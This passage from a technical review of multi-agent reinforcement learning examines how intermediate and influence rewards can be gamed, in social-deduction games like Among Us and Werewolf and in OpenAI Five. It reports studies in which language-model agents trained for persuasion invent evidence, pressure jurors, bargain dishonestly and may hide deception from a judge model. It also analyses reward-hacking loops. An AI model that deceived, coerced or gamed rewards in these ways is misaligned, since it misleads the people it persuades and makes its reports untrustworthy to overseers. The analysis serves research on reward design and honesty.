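u₂ + γ [1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂)] V₂(s′).

Here u₂ is agent 2's curiosity bonus for reaching rarely visited states, and V₂ is agent 2's expected future reward, including curiosity bonuses.

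For example, a door might open only while agent 1 stands on a switch, and agent 1 might be there for 20 per cent of agent 2's attempts to go through. When agent 2 gets through, agent 1's EITI reward is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, regardless of what is behind the door. Its EDTI reward, ignoring the discount, is u₂ plus 0.8 times the value of being in the next room. If the room is useless, the EDTI reward shrinks as agent 2's curiosity fades.

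Wang and colleagues tested this in a maze with four rooms, only one of which led to a reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, EITI still gave three doors equal weight. EDTI's rewards were noisy at first because they also included curiosity, but they eventually favoured the door that led to the reward, and its agents performed better than EITI's. EITI did better than EDTI in games where every interaction was useful. Agents trained with either method also learned to push a box that moved only when two agents pushed together. The other methods struggled to earn any reward in that task.

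Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) later got different results for the maze. In *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, they compared their own method with both earlier methods and the original influence reward on versions of two of these tasks.

| | Box task: average team reward | Maze: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original influence reward | 87 | 25% |
| EITI | 75 | 46% |
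| EDTI | 136 | 34% |

EDTI did best of the three on the box task, but EITI did better than EDTI in the maze, even though filtering out useless doors should have helped EDTI most there. Weighting influence by value is sensible, but these experiments don't show that it reliably improves learning.

EDTI still has part of the problem with predictable leaders. Suppose agent 1 now opens the door on 90 per cent of attempts. Under the formula, opening it earns 0.1 times the value of the next room, while keeping it shut earns 0.9 times the value of waiting outside. Ignoring curiosity, if the room is worth less than nine times as much as waiting, agent 1 gets a larger EDTI reward for keeping its teammate out. The team's reward discourages this, and the program estimates the probabilities from all of training, so the effect would build up slowly.

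*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann et al., 2025) combines three kinds of reward. An agent can be rewarded for its influence on each teammate's policy, for that influence multiplied by the teammate's reward, and for its effect on the teammate's expected return. The researchers tested each kind separately in a game where four agents choose between consuming goods and working to increase everyone's future supply. All three did better than curiosity alone, and influence multiplied by the teammate's reward gave the highest and steadiest returns. As in Cleanup, the policy for messages received no environmental reward.

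The second kind still has a flaw, because it uses the reward the teammate received instead of the change in that reward caused by the message. If a message leads a teammate to take an action worth 1 instead of one worth 3, the sender earns a positive reward even though the message reduced its teammate's reward by 2.

Kölle and colleagues also average over all the messages the agent did not send, weighting them equally. This removes the penalty for being predictable, since a sender can always send the same message and still earn the influence reward. But the result depends on how the listener would react to messages it may never have received, and training does little to make those reactions sensible.

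Two methods from 2026 use the team's results more directly. Yu and colleagues reward an agent for its effect on its teammates, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the team's prospects have just improved. They report average gains over leading earlier methods of 26.9 per cent in a set of simple movement games and 10.1 per cent in StarCraft battles. But the multiplier is the same for the whole team, so an agent that obstructs one teammate can still earn a reward if another greatly improves the team's prospects at the same moment. And because the multiplier is never negative, it can reduce the reward for harmful influence but can't turn it into a penalty.

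*CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, multiplies an agent's influence on another driver's action by how much better that action was for the team than the driver's average choice. The second PIMAEX reward lacks this comparison, which can discourage influence that leads to bad actions. The comparison still relies on an estimate of the team's future reward, so an agent can earn more by influencing others towards situations where the estimate is too high.

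### Returning favours and injuries

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) criticizes KL divergence for measuring how much another agent's actions change without capturing how they change. To encourage cooperation, an agent needs to reward particular actions, and it can't identify them from the size of the change.

Their alternative begins with value influence, which is how much one agent's action raises or lowers another's expected return compared with its usual behaviour. Each agent of their design, called a Reciprocator, keeps a running balance B. It adds the partner's influence on its own return and subtracts its influence on the partner's. At each step its extra reward is

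B × (its value influence on the partner),

using the balance from the step before. If the partner has been helpful and B is 2, an action that raises the partner's expected return by 0.5 earns 1, while an action that lowers it by 0.5 costs 1. If B is −2, these rewards are reversed.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners playing each other averaged a reward of −1.98. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the ordinary learner −1.06. In Coins, a game where taking the other player's coins hurts that player, two Reciprocators soon learned to collect mainly their own coins.

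Zhou and colleagues observed this problem with predictable agents in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with sampled games. Once the ordinary learner cooperated predictably, its measured influence fell towards zero. With its extra reward fading, the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more often, and its measured influence rose again. The Reciprocator returned to cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

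The formula could also create a reward loop. Suppose the balance, B, is 0.5 and the partner does nothing to change it. The Reciprocator helps by 1, earns 0.5 and brings the balance to −0.5. It then harms the partner by 1, earns another 0.5 and brings the balance back to 0.5. It could repeat this indefinitely, although the partner would end up no better off. Zhou and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and the reward would shrink if the program learned to predict the alternation. Even without a loop, an agent with a negative balance earns reward for harming its partner, which could prolong a feud.

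### Keeping options open

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect its own future. Formally, it is the highest mutual information the agent could achieve between a sequence of its actions and its later state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents and contrasts it with the influence reward. Other agents' actions count as noise, and an agent can maximize its own empowerment or another agent's.

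Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, so the agent doesn't have to act randomly to keep it. If the leader in the copying example could choose between two actions with different results, it would have one bit of empowerment even if it always chose the winning one.

But an agent can gain control at another's expense. Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic cord, each turned by its own agent. When the agents had similar strength, both pendulums could reach the upright position. When one was much stronger, it tended to hold itself upright and restrain the other. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, maximizing individual empowerment split the group into two streams moving in opposite directions. None of these experiments included a task reward, so they don't show whether empowerment helps agents win. Rewarding empowerment could encourage agents to delay a win,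 since an agent has nothing left to control once the game is over.

Rewarding an agent for another agent's empowerment avoids some of this selfishness. In the pendulum experiment, a helpful partner allowed a weak agent to reach positions it couldn't reach alone. However, the reward still depends only on the chosen agent's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant that increases one simulated person's empowerment can leave a bystander in the same space with less control.

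## Rewards for changing beliefs and votes in hidden-role games

An agent can earn the same influence reward for leading a teammate towards the right answer or away from it. In a hidden-role game, the training program has a record of who the imposter or the werewolves are, so designers can specifically reward an agent for moving other players' beliefs towards the truth. Sarkar and colleagues used a belief-change reward of this kind in Among Us, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded accurate beliefs and influence over votes in Werewolf and Avalon. Both teams report large gains in win rate. In Among Us, most of the gain came from teaching agents to interpret the game and its discussions, and the reward for changing other players' beliefs added little.

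### How the belief-change reward works

Before each discussion and after every message, the Among Us program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for if it had to vote immediately. The answers don't affect the game. The program takes the probability that each crewmate's language model gives to the true imposter, and adds these up:

B_t = Σ πᵏ(q | τᵏ_t),

where q is a vote for the true imposter, τᵏ_t is everything crewmate k has seen, heard and done by time t, and the sum runs over the living crewmates. If three crewmates are alive and each suspects the other three players equally, B is 1. If all three are certain and right, B is 3.

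Sarkar and colleagues first use these answers to train listening. Training minimizes the listening loss, which is −log π(q | τ) for one answer. A crewmate that gives the true imposter a probability of one third has a loss of about 1.10, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. This is supervised learning, in which the program supplies the right answer, rather than a reward, so a crewmate gains nothing by steering the game towards situations where the imposter is easy to spot.

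The speaking reward goes to the crewmate that has just sent a message:

r = B_t − B_t′,

where t′ is the time of the previous survey. An accusation that raises B from 1.0 to 1.6 earns the accuser 0.6. Imposters learn with the sign reversed, so they earn reward for making the crewmates less sure of the truth. These are large rewards compared with the result of the game. If the crewmates' messages take B from 1 to 3, they earn 2 between them, which is also the difference between a win and a loss.

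### A doubled win rate, mostly from listening

Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared several combinations of rewards and losses. In every test, the imposter and one crewmate used a frozen policy trained only on the listening loss.

| Training | Result in the standard five-player game |
|---|---|
| None | Won less than 20 per cent of games |
| Rewards for winning and for tasks | Much better, but poor at identifying the imposter |
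| Listening loss only | Good at identifying the imposter, poor at choosing actions |
| Winning, tasks and listening | Much better than winning and tasks alone |
| Winning, tasks, listening and speaking | Slightly better again, with twice the win rate of winning and tasks alone |

Training with the listening loss alone raised the model's accuracy at naming the imposter from 20 to 62 per cent. When the researchers took a model that could already identify imposters and trained it on wins and tasks without the listening loss, it soon voted for every player with equal probability. It lost the skill because the result of the game was too weak a signal of good voting.

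The speaking reward made a relatively small difference. Sarkar and colleagues explain that agents with the listening loss already tended to share their suspicions, which helped teammates that had learned to interpret them. Even the small gain is hard to attribute to the speaking reward, because the researchers set the weight of the listening loss to 3.0 with the speaking reward and 0.1 without it, to keep training stable. This thirtyfold difference could account for some or all of the gain.

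The full system also remained effective against imposters that adapted. Crewmates and imposters took turns training against each other's earlier versions, and after a few rounds the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 across runs. This is stronger evidence of good play than a high win rate against a fixed imposter, because each new imposter could learn the crewmates' weaknesses.

### What a speaker can gain by waiting

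The changes in B after every message in a discussion add up to the final B minus the starting B, as with a potential, because the intermediate values cancel. But each crewmate is rewarded only for the changes that follow its own messages. Its total reward is therefore the overall rise in B minus the changes on other players' turns, so it can gain reward by raising B again after other players lower it.

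For example, suppose four crewmates are alive in a larger game, so B starts at 1.0 and can rise to 4.0. One of them has a clue that means little to it alone but a lot to the others. This crewmate speaks twice, and other players, including the imposter, speak in between.

| | Start | After its first turn | Before its second turn | After its second turn | Speaking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
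| Gives the clue at once, repeats it later | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Says nothing useful at first, then gives the clue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |

The crewmate waits while the imposter misleads the others, then earns extra speaking reward for correcting them, even though the crewmates end the discussion less sure of the truth.

Sarkar and colleagues do not report this exploit, and in the example the incentive is weak. Losing instead of winning lowers the reward by 2, so the extra 0.1 is outweighed if waiting reduces the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. The crewmate should also give the clue at once if discounting makes a reward on the second turn worth less than about 95 per cent of the same reward on the first. The incentive would be stronger in a longer discussion, where an imposter can do more damage between turns.

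A designer could remove the incentive to wait by giving every crewmate the change in B after every message, including the imposter's. If B also counted as zero before and after each discussion, this would be potential-based shaping, which would leave each crewmate's best responses unchanged. However, all the crewmates would earn the same reward, however little each had contributed. The speaking reward avoids this credit assignment problem but creates the incentive to wait.

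B is also an imperfect measure of success. It is the expected number of crewmates who would vote for the imposter, but the imposter is ejected only if it receives more votes than anyone else. Persuading the first crewmate therefore earns as much reward as persuading the one whose vote decides the result. B also includes the speaker's own belief, so a crewmate can earn reward for a message that makes only itself more certain. Leaving the speaker out of the sum would prevent this.

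### Silent crewmates

When all the crewmates learned at the same time, they sometimes settled on a convention of producing a blank line on their turns. The imposter was then the only player who spoke, and the crewmates voted it out. In other runs, the crewmates learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness a murder or vote out anyone who left. Sarkar and colleagues report that these strategies won nearly every game in the first round of self-play. The strategies would fail if the imposter knew about them or if a crewmate didn't follow them.

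The reward for winning is enough to explain both conventions, because both won games against the imposters of the time. The speaking reward would not have prevented the silence either. Once the crewmates know the convention, they can infer from a blank line that its sender is innocent. With three crewmates and an imposter alive, the first crewmate to stay silent leaves each of the other two with two suspects instead of three. This raises B from 1 to about 1.33, so the silent crewmate earns 0.33.

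The researchers solved the problem by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training. This crewmate talked in discussions and moved around the map, so teammates who relied on the conventions would mistake it for the imposter. The conventions then made the crewmates lose votes and games, so the reward for winning began to discourage those conventions.

Freezing one crewmate prevents only the conventions that this crewmate breaks. The other crewmates might still share signals that it neither uses nor disrupts. The main tests also used the same frozen policy as training, so they don't show how well the learned crewmates would play with unfamiliar partners.

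Training agents to choose actions caused a different failure. Each action in the game has its own token, and training made these tokens more likely everywhere, so agents began using them instead of English in discussions. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by also training the agents to predict what they would observe next.

### Where invented evidence comes from

Crewmates sometimes made up evidence. The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether the listeners reach the right conclusion, not on whether the speaker's statements are true. A crewmate can expect a positive reward for lying even when it isn't sure who the imposter is. Suppose an invented sighting of Green raises B by 0.6 if Green is the imposter and lowers it by 0.3 otherwise. The speaker then expects a positive reward whenever it thinks Green is more than one-third likely to be the imposter.

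But the reward for winning also encourages convincing lies, and a small model may misremember the game. Sarkar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the unsupported statements come from poor recall. They also did not compare how often crewmates invented evidence with and without the speaking reward, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

A study outside hidden-role games provides better evidence about rewards for persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. In each game, the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and sent three messages to another language model acting as a juror. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final belief in conviction minus the initial belief, plus a small reward for using the right format.

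When the juror started out 10 per cent in favour of conviction, training raised the average change in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Training against a neutral juror had a weaker effect, with false information in 73 per cent of games rather than nearly all. Prosecutors also began to pressure the juror, for instance by urging it to update its belief.

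In these trials, one agent, the prosecutor, sent all the persuasive messages and earned reward for the whole change in belief, so it could not gain by timing its messages. Fixing the timing problem in Among Us would therefore not remove the incentive to invent evidence. The comparison is limited because the prosecutor earned reward for a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, and the juror never learned to distrust the prosecutor. In Among Us, speakers earned reward only for belief in the true imposter, and most of their listeners were learning.

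Some of the prosecutors' invented claims may have been mistakes. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising such claims as false, especially when Wei and colleagues asked them in the middle of a trial. Extra training made the models almost perfect at this task, but they still used about as many deceptive and coercive strategies as before, since the reward for persuasion was the same.

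Penalties worked better but limited the gain in persuasion. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of deceptive or coercive strategy used in a game, the average number of types fell by more than half, but the change in the juror's belief grew by only about 27 per cent. Starting training from honest examples written by a stronger model improved both results. Pressure on the juror fell more than false or distorted claims did. The same judge model supplied the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so prosecutors may partly have learned to deceive in ways it missed.

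Language models can also learn to deceive without any reward for persuasion. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained models to bargain over everyday goods and rewarded each one only for how good a deal it got. On an honesty scale from 0 to 4, trained buyers' scores fell by 0.35 and trained sellers' by up to 0.72. In one condition, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. When one model learned to play both sides, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the amount available.

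Other studies fit this pattern. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model for its economic gains from deals, and the model progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to win sales, votes or attention improved their performance slightly but sharply increased deception. Removing the speaking reward from Among Us would therefore not guarantee that crewmates are honest.

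### Training on the result alone

Zhang and colleagues first tried to train language models without any intermediate reward. In each of six hidden-information games, one player learned while the others used fixed models. The learner received 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The results were unstable. The average reward fell from a peak of about 0.88 to about 0.38 in Werewolf, and from a peak of about 0.75 to about 0.50 in Deception, a murder-mystery game. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The highest final reward was about 0.63, in Secret Hitler.

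The peak in Werewolf is the highest of many noisy measurements, so the fall after it may not mean that the agent learned a skill and then lost it. If each measurement averaged eight games, a player that always won half its games would reach 0.88 or more about once in every 28 measurements. The runs show that training on the result alone did not reliably improve the agent's play, which is weaker evidence than a real collapse would be.

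The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. Even after the good team completes enough missions, the evil team can still win if its Assassin correctly names Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. When the learner always played the Assassin, training on the result alone produced a clear and lasting improvement. The final reward was a much clearer signal for this role because it depended largely on one decision. The Assassin's messages also became much shorter, as it agreed briefly during the missions and focused on the final guess.

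Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, also trained a model on Werewolf with almost no reward except the result. A single model played every role, and the werewolves won about 72 per cent of games with the trained version, up from about 55 per cent. But training easily failed without two safeguards. The researchers first trained the model on games by human experts, and they used another model to check every message. A message that contained repeated instructions or mixed languages, for example, earned no reward even if its sender won.

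Jiang and colleagues call these failures reward hacking, but "poor credit assignment" describes many of them better. Every self-play game has a winning side, so that side's bad messages earn reward whether or not they helped.

Their reward also had a small intermediate element, because players eliminated early received only 75 per cent of the reward for a win. This can discourage useful sacrifices. Suppose a player can stay alive and give its team a 60 per cent chance of winning, or sacrifice itself and raise that chance to 75 per cent. Staying alive earns 0.60 of the full reward on average, while the sacrifice earns 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The reward therefore favours staying alive, even though the team will win less often.

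### Reading the game and steering votes

Zhang and colleagues then trained two skills separately: working out hidden roles from what players say and do (social reading) and changing how players vote (social influence).

In the two games tested, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55 to 78 per cent at identifying teams in Avalon and from 46 to 65 per cent at finding the wolves in Werewolf. Accuracy also improved in the other completed runs. The researchers describe the Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B as a placeholder until a stable run finishes, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

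To test influence, researchers trained an agent to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins by protecting it. The agent chose an innocent player as its target and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf.

| Model | Change in votes for the chosen target | Change in werewolf team's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +48.0% |
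| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +4.1% |

Because the Minion chose its own target, it could also earn reward by picking a player whom the others already suspected. A higher score could reflect better predictions rather than more influence. The higher win rates show that the Minions' play became more useful, but not which of the two skills improved.

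An Avalon experiment better isolated influence. Other players voted on a proposed team before the trained agent spoke and again after reading its message. Across five models, the share of final decisions that went the intended way rose by 10.6 to 21.3 per cent, and other players became more likely to change their votes in that direction.

### Training a whole side

For full games, Zhang and colleagues used one model to control every player on a side and trained it with

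R = λ_read R_read + λ_inf R_inf + λ_aux R_aux − λ_fmt P_fmt − λ_leak P_leak,

where each λ is a weight. R_read measures how accurately the agents identify hidden roles, and R_inf measures whether other players' later decisions match the agents' stated aims. R_aux rewards events such as voting out an enemy or protecting a teammate. The last two terms penalize badly formatted answers and illegal disclosure of secret information. The result of the game is not in the formula, so the win rate was a held-out measure.

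| | Win rate | Reading score by the end | Influence score by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | 0.25 to nearly 1.0 | about 0.70 | above 0.60 |
| Werewolf, nine players | 0.10 to 0.95–1.00 | above its starting level, but uneven | about 0.70 |
| Avalon | near 0 to 0.65–0.75 | 0.85–0.90 | near 1.0 |

These are large improvements in a measure that the agents weren't directly trained on. The reading and influence scores are also averages over each game, so an agent can't raise them just by making more predictions or sending more messages.

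An average can still reward delay if later predictions are easier. In a separate Werewolf experiment, a trained player's score for finding the wolves was about 0.53 on the first day, 0.68 on the second and 0.75 on the third. At those scores, a one-day game would average 0.53 and a three-day game 0.65, even though the player was no better at finding the wolves. Zhang and colleagues don't report agents prolonging games for this reason, and the high win rates suggest it wasn't a serious problem.

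The influence score in Werewolf credits good players for votes that follow them against a wolf, so they don't earn it for persuading the group to remove an innocent. But unlike the Avalon experiment, it has no vote from before the message to compare with, so a player can earn influence reward by naming a wolf whom the others were about to vote out anyway.

### When influence doesn't lead to wins

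Late in the Avalon training, the influence score was close to its maximum, but the trained side still lost between a quarter and a third of its games. Further gains in influence could hardly have raised the win rate, and a designer who watched only the influence score would have thought the agents had almost nothing left to learn.

Influence can also reduce the win rate. Before training any models on full games, Zhang and colleagues tested instructions alone by asking the good players in Werewolf to state their beliefs about hidden roles, plan how to influence others, or do both.

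| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

For Qwen3-4B, planning influence without stating beliefs lowered the win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, probably because the players coordinated more effectively against the wrong people. If each figure comes from 100 games, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The reading instructions were more dependable and helped all five models.

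*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) also found that adding explicit beliefs to the agents' instructions, without further training, raised the good side's win rate from 0.205 to 0.390 over 200 matched pairs of games.

The full-game policy shows a similar difference between reading and influence. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained good side in nine-player Werewolf against wolves controlled by nine different models, and it won between 72 and 96 per cent of the 100 games against each. Across opponents, its win rate correlated at about 0.91 with its reading score but only 0.49 with how often other players followed its intended votes. Other players followed it more often against Qwen-Turbo than against Qwen3.7-Max (71.5 versus 62.5 per cent of the time), but it won fewer games (87 versus 94 per cent). Nine opponents are too few for a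 precise comparison, but these results don't support treating influence as a substitute for winning.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) had already found, in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, that an agent could change other players' beliefs without winning much more. They trained a lone red player to stop a blue team from rescuing a general. The red player earned a bonus for actions that should make others less likely to guess its role. If an action had a probability of 0.1 for a red player but 0.2 on average across the roles the player might have, the bonus was −log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.69, before weighting.

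The bonus misled the blue players. On average, they gave other players' true roles a probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 when the red player had no bonus. Guessing only from the number of players in each role would have given 0.659. But red's average score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and 10 is a win, and the blue team eventually learned to win about as well as before. Aitchison and colleagues kept the bonus to roughly a quarter of red's reward so that winning would remain its main goal. They leave open whether a larger bonus would help red win or distract it.

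### How much the full-game wins prove

The near-perfect win rates in Werewolf came from games against opponents that did not learn during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training the opponents at the same time could cause escalation or cycles. Their tests with other wolf models make it less likely that the policy exploited one opponent's habits, but none of these wolves adapted to the policy. In Among Us, the crewmates played against imposters that did adapt, and won only slightly more than half their games. The win rates come from different games and can't be compared directly, but opponents that adapt are a harder test.

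The good players in Werewolf may also have come to rely on habits that only copies of themselves would understand. One trained model controlled all of them, with no frozen partner, much as in the Among Us runs that produced silent crewmates. Those crewmates also won nearly every game at first. Zhang and colleagues don't report a similar convention, and their agents kept talking. However, the tests with other models replaced only the wolves, so they can't show whether the good players had developed such habits.

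Holding out the win rate was a good precaution, but the training reward was still close to a reward for winning, because the good side wins Werewolf by removing the wolves and R_aux includes a reward for voting out an enemy. The full-game runs used all the reward terms together, so they don't show how much reading and influence each contributed. A designer could learn more by training one team on R_aux alone and comparing its win rate with the full system's.

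Zhang and colleagues collected 178 ratings of complete games from raters who didn't know which policy they were judging. On a five-point scale, the average rating for overall quality rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The paper attributes all the ratings to invited human participants, but other details suggest that a language model supplied some of them. The paper refers to a "scalable evaluator" and repeats the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the wolves, in case the evaluator and the opponent overlapped. That check makes sense only if Qwen3.7-Plus, or a related model, was also a rater. The "scalable" part of the evaluation has 74 pairs of games, which would account for 148 of the 178 ratings. The scores may still reflect better play, but they are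 not reliable evidence of what people thought of the play.

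## Individual, team and zero-sum versions of an intermediate reward

Designers can give the reward for a subgoal to the player who reaches it or to the whole team, and they can also penalize the opposing team. For example, the speaking reward in Among Us could go to one crewmate or to all of them. The choice changes how agents can game the reward, even if the subgoal and the size of the reward stay the same.

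### Rewarding the player or the team

Suppose each player on a team of five gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the player who captures a post gets 0.05. One player is about to capture a post when a teammate who is guarding the base sees a chance to get there first. Leaving the base lowers the team's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which lowers the guard's expected reward by 0.04. The capture adds 0.05, so the guard goes. The team captures no more posts and wins less often.

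If all five players get 0.05 no matter who captures the post, the guard has no reason to leave. But this version encourages free riding when some losses fall on individual players. Suppose capturing the post carries a 10 per cent risk of dying, and a player who dies loses 1. A player who goes to the post then loses 0.1 on average and gains only 0.05, so each player does better by leaving the job to someone else. The post stays empty, although capturing it would give the five players 0.25 in total.

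When the players share every reward and penalty, nobody gains by free riding. The remaining problem is credit assignment, which becomes harder as the team grows. If each of N players adds an equal and independent amount of randomness to the shared reward, a player needs about N times as many games to detect the effect of its own actions. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that the variance of the noise in each agent's learning signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

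### Two teams that trade a post

Opposing teams can also farm a reward together. Suppose each team gets 0.05 whenever it captures a post, and the two teams take turns capturing it. After 100 captures each, both have earned 5, while winning the game earns 1. Each team only has to learn that if it leaves the post lightly guarded, it will soon have another chance to capture it, so the teams don't need to communicate or agree. This works like the single agent's loop, except that each team relies on the other to reset the reward.

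The usual remedy is to subtract the opponent's intermediate reward from the team's own. Each team then gets 0.05 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 0 from the exchange, and a win is worth more than any amount of trading. With discounting, the team that captures the post first keeps an advantage of at most 0.05.

Subtracting the opposing team's reward can't correct for rewarding the wrong subgoal. Suppose a team can spend a match either attacking the enemy base or capturing posts. An attacking team wins 60 per cent of the time against a team that captures posts, but finishes ten captures behind.

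| | Average reward from the result | Posts, after subtraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that attacks | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Team that captures posts | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If both teams capture posts, each gets 0 on average, and a team that switched to attacking would get −0.3. Capturing posts is therefore an equilibrium, even though both teams would usually lose to an opponent that attacked. In training, each team has an average return of zero and wins half its games, as it would if both played perfectly.

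Subtracting the opponent's intermediate reward also leaves a team with a reason to delay winning if it earns that reward faster than its opponent. Suppose each of five posts gives 0.01 for every step a team holds it. A team that holds three posts to its opponent's two gains a net 0.01 per step. If winning gives a reward of 1, a team that is sure to win can double its total by delaying the win for 100 steps.

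Designers who use subtraction should still record each team's reward before subtracting. In the trading example, the problem would be obvious from the original rewards of 5 but invisible in the subtracted ones.

### The rewards behind OpenAI Five

The best-known system to use this kind of subtraction is OpenAI Five, which Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building, called the ancient. Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game. OpenAI Five trained by self-play for ten months and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

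The researchers wrote the reward function at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and later made only small changes. The table lists some of its terms. Every hero on the team receives a team reward.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Damaging the enemy ancient | 5 for all of its health | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
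| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | Hero |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 for a full bar | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |

Destroying a barracks earns a larger reward than winning, although destroying the ancient earns another 5 for the damage. Killing an enemy carries a penalty because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the researchers wanted to reduce the total reward for a kill.

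Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but say its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero earns reward for gaining gold but is not penalised when it spends or loses that gold, so the rewards don't cancel. The health reward is closer to a potential, because a hero that takes damage and then heals regains about as much reward as it lost.

The program subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If a hero earns 0.6 for collecting 100 gold, each enemy loses 0.12, and the ten rewards add up to zero. An earlier description of the system, *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), explains that this prevents the teams from "finding positive-sum situations", such as the trade in the previous example. The subtraction also rewards a team for saving a tower that would otherwise have fallen, so defence doesn't need a separate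 reward.

Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the later stages produce more reward. To keep these stages from dominating training, the program multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 45 minutes, an intermediate reward is worth about a tenth of its original value. The reduction also makes farming late in the game less attractive compared with winning.

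### Team spirit

OpenAI Five moved gradually from individual to team rewards. If ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned itself and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call team spirit. Suppose a hero takes gold worth 0.6 that a teammate was about to collect. The hero gains 0.6(1 − τ) by doing so, which is 0.42 when τ is 0.3, 0.12 when τ is 0.8 and nothing when τ is 1.

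The researchers started with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1.0. In the 2018 version, they raised it from 0.2 to 0.97. They wanted a high value by the end because the team's success was the real objective, but a low value early on gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions. Short experiments supported the low start. A value of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The experiments covered only early training, so they don't show that 1.0 is best at the end. When the researchers later trained a second system from scratch, it matched OpenAI Five's skill with τ at only 0.8.

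That second run had an unexpected problem with the Divine Rapier, an item that a hero drops when it dies and an enemy can pick up. As agents began to use the item, both their reward and their skill rating fell, so this was not reward hacking. The original system had encountered the item only after τ reached 1, and the researchers suspect that at lower values, the transfer of such a valuable item made rewards too erratic to predict.

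### Where the Dota rewards and winning came apart

At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one of the map's three lanes and fight whoever came. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers responded by assigning heroes to lanes and penalizing them for leaving. In a later experiment, this made little difference.

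While fixing a bug, a team member accidentally improved the network by setting 128 of its learned parameters to zero. The new version won about 55 per cent of its games against the old one, but its intermediate rewards were about the same. Berner and colleagues believe that training had not found this improvement because the change raised the win rate without raising the training reward.

They also tried a small training run with no intermediate rewards. To their surprise, the agents learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, reaching a skill rating of 155 compared with about 100 for the script. The agents played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of a game, and they needed far more training than agents with the full reward. The comparison is imperfect because the win-only agents looked an hour ahead and the others only three minutes. It suggests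 that the intermediate rewards greatly sped up learning, but can't show which agents would have played better after ten months.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

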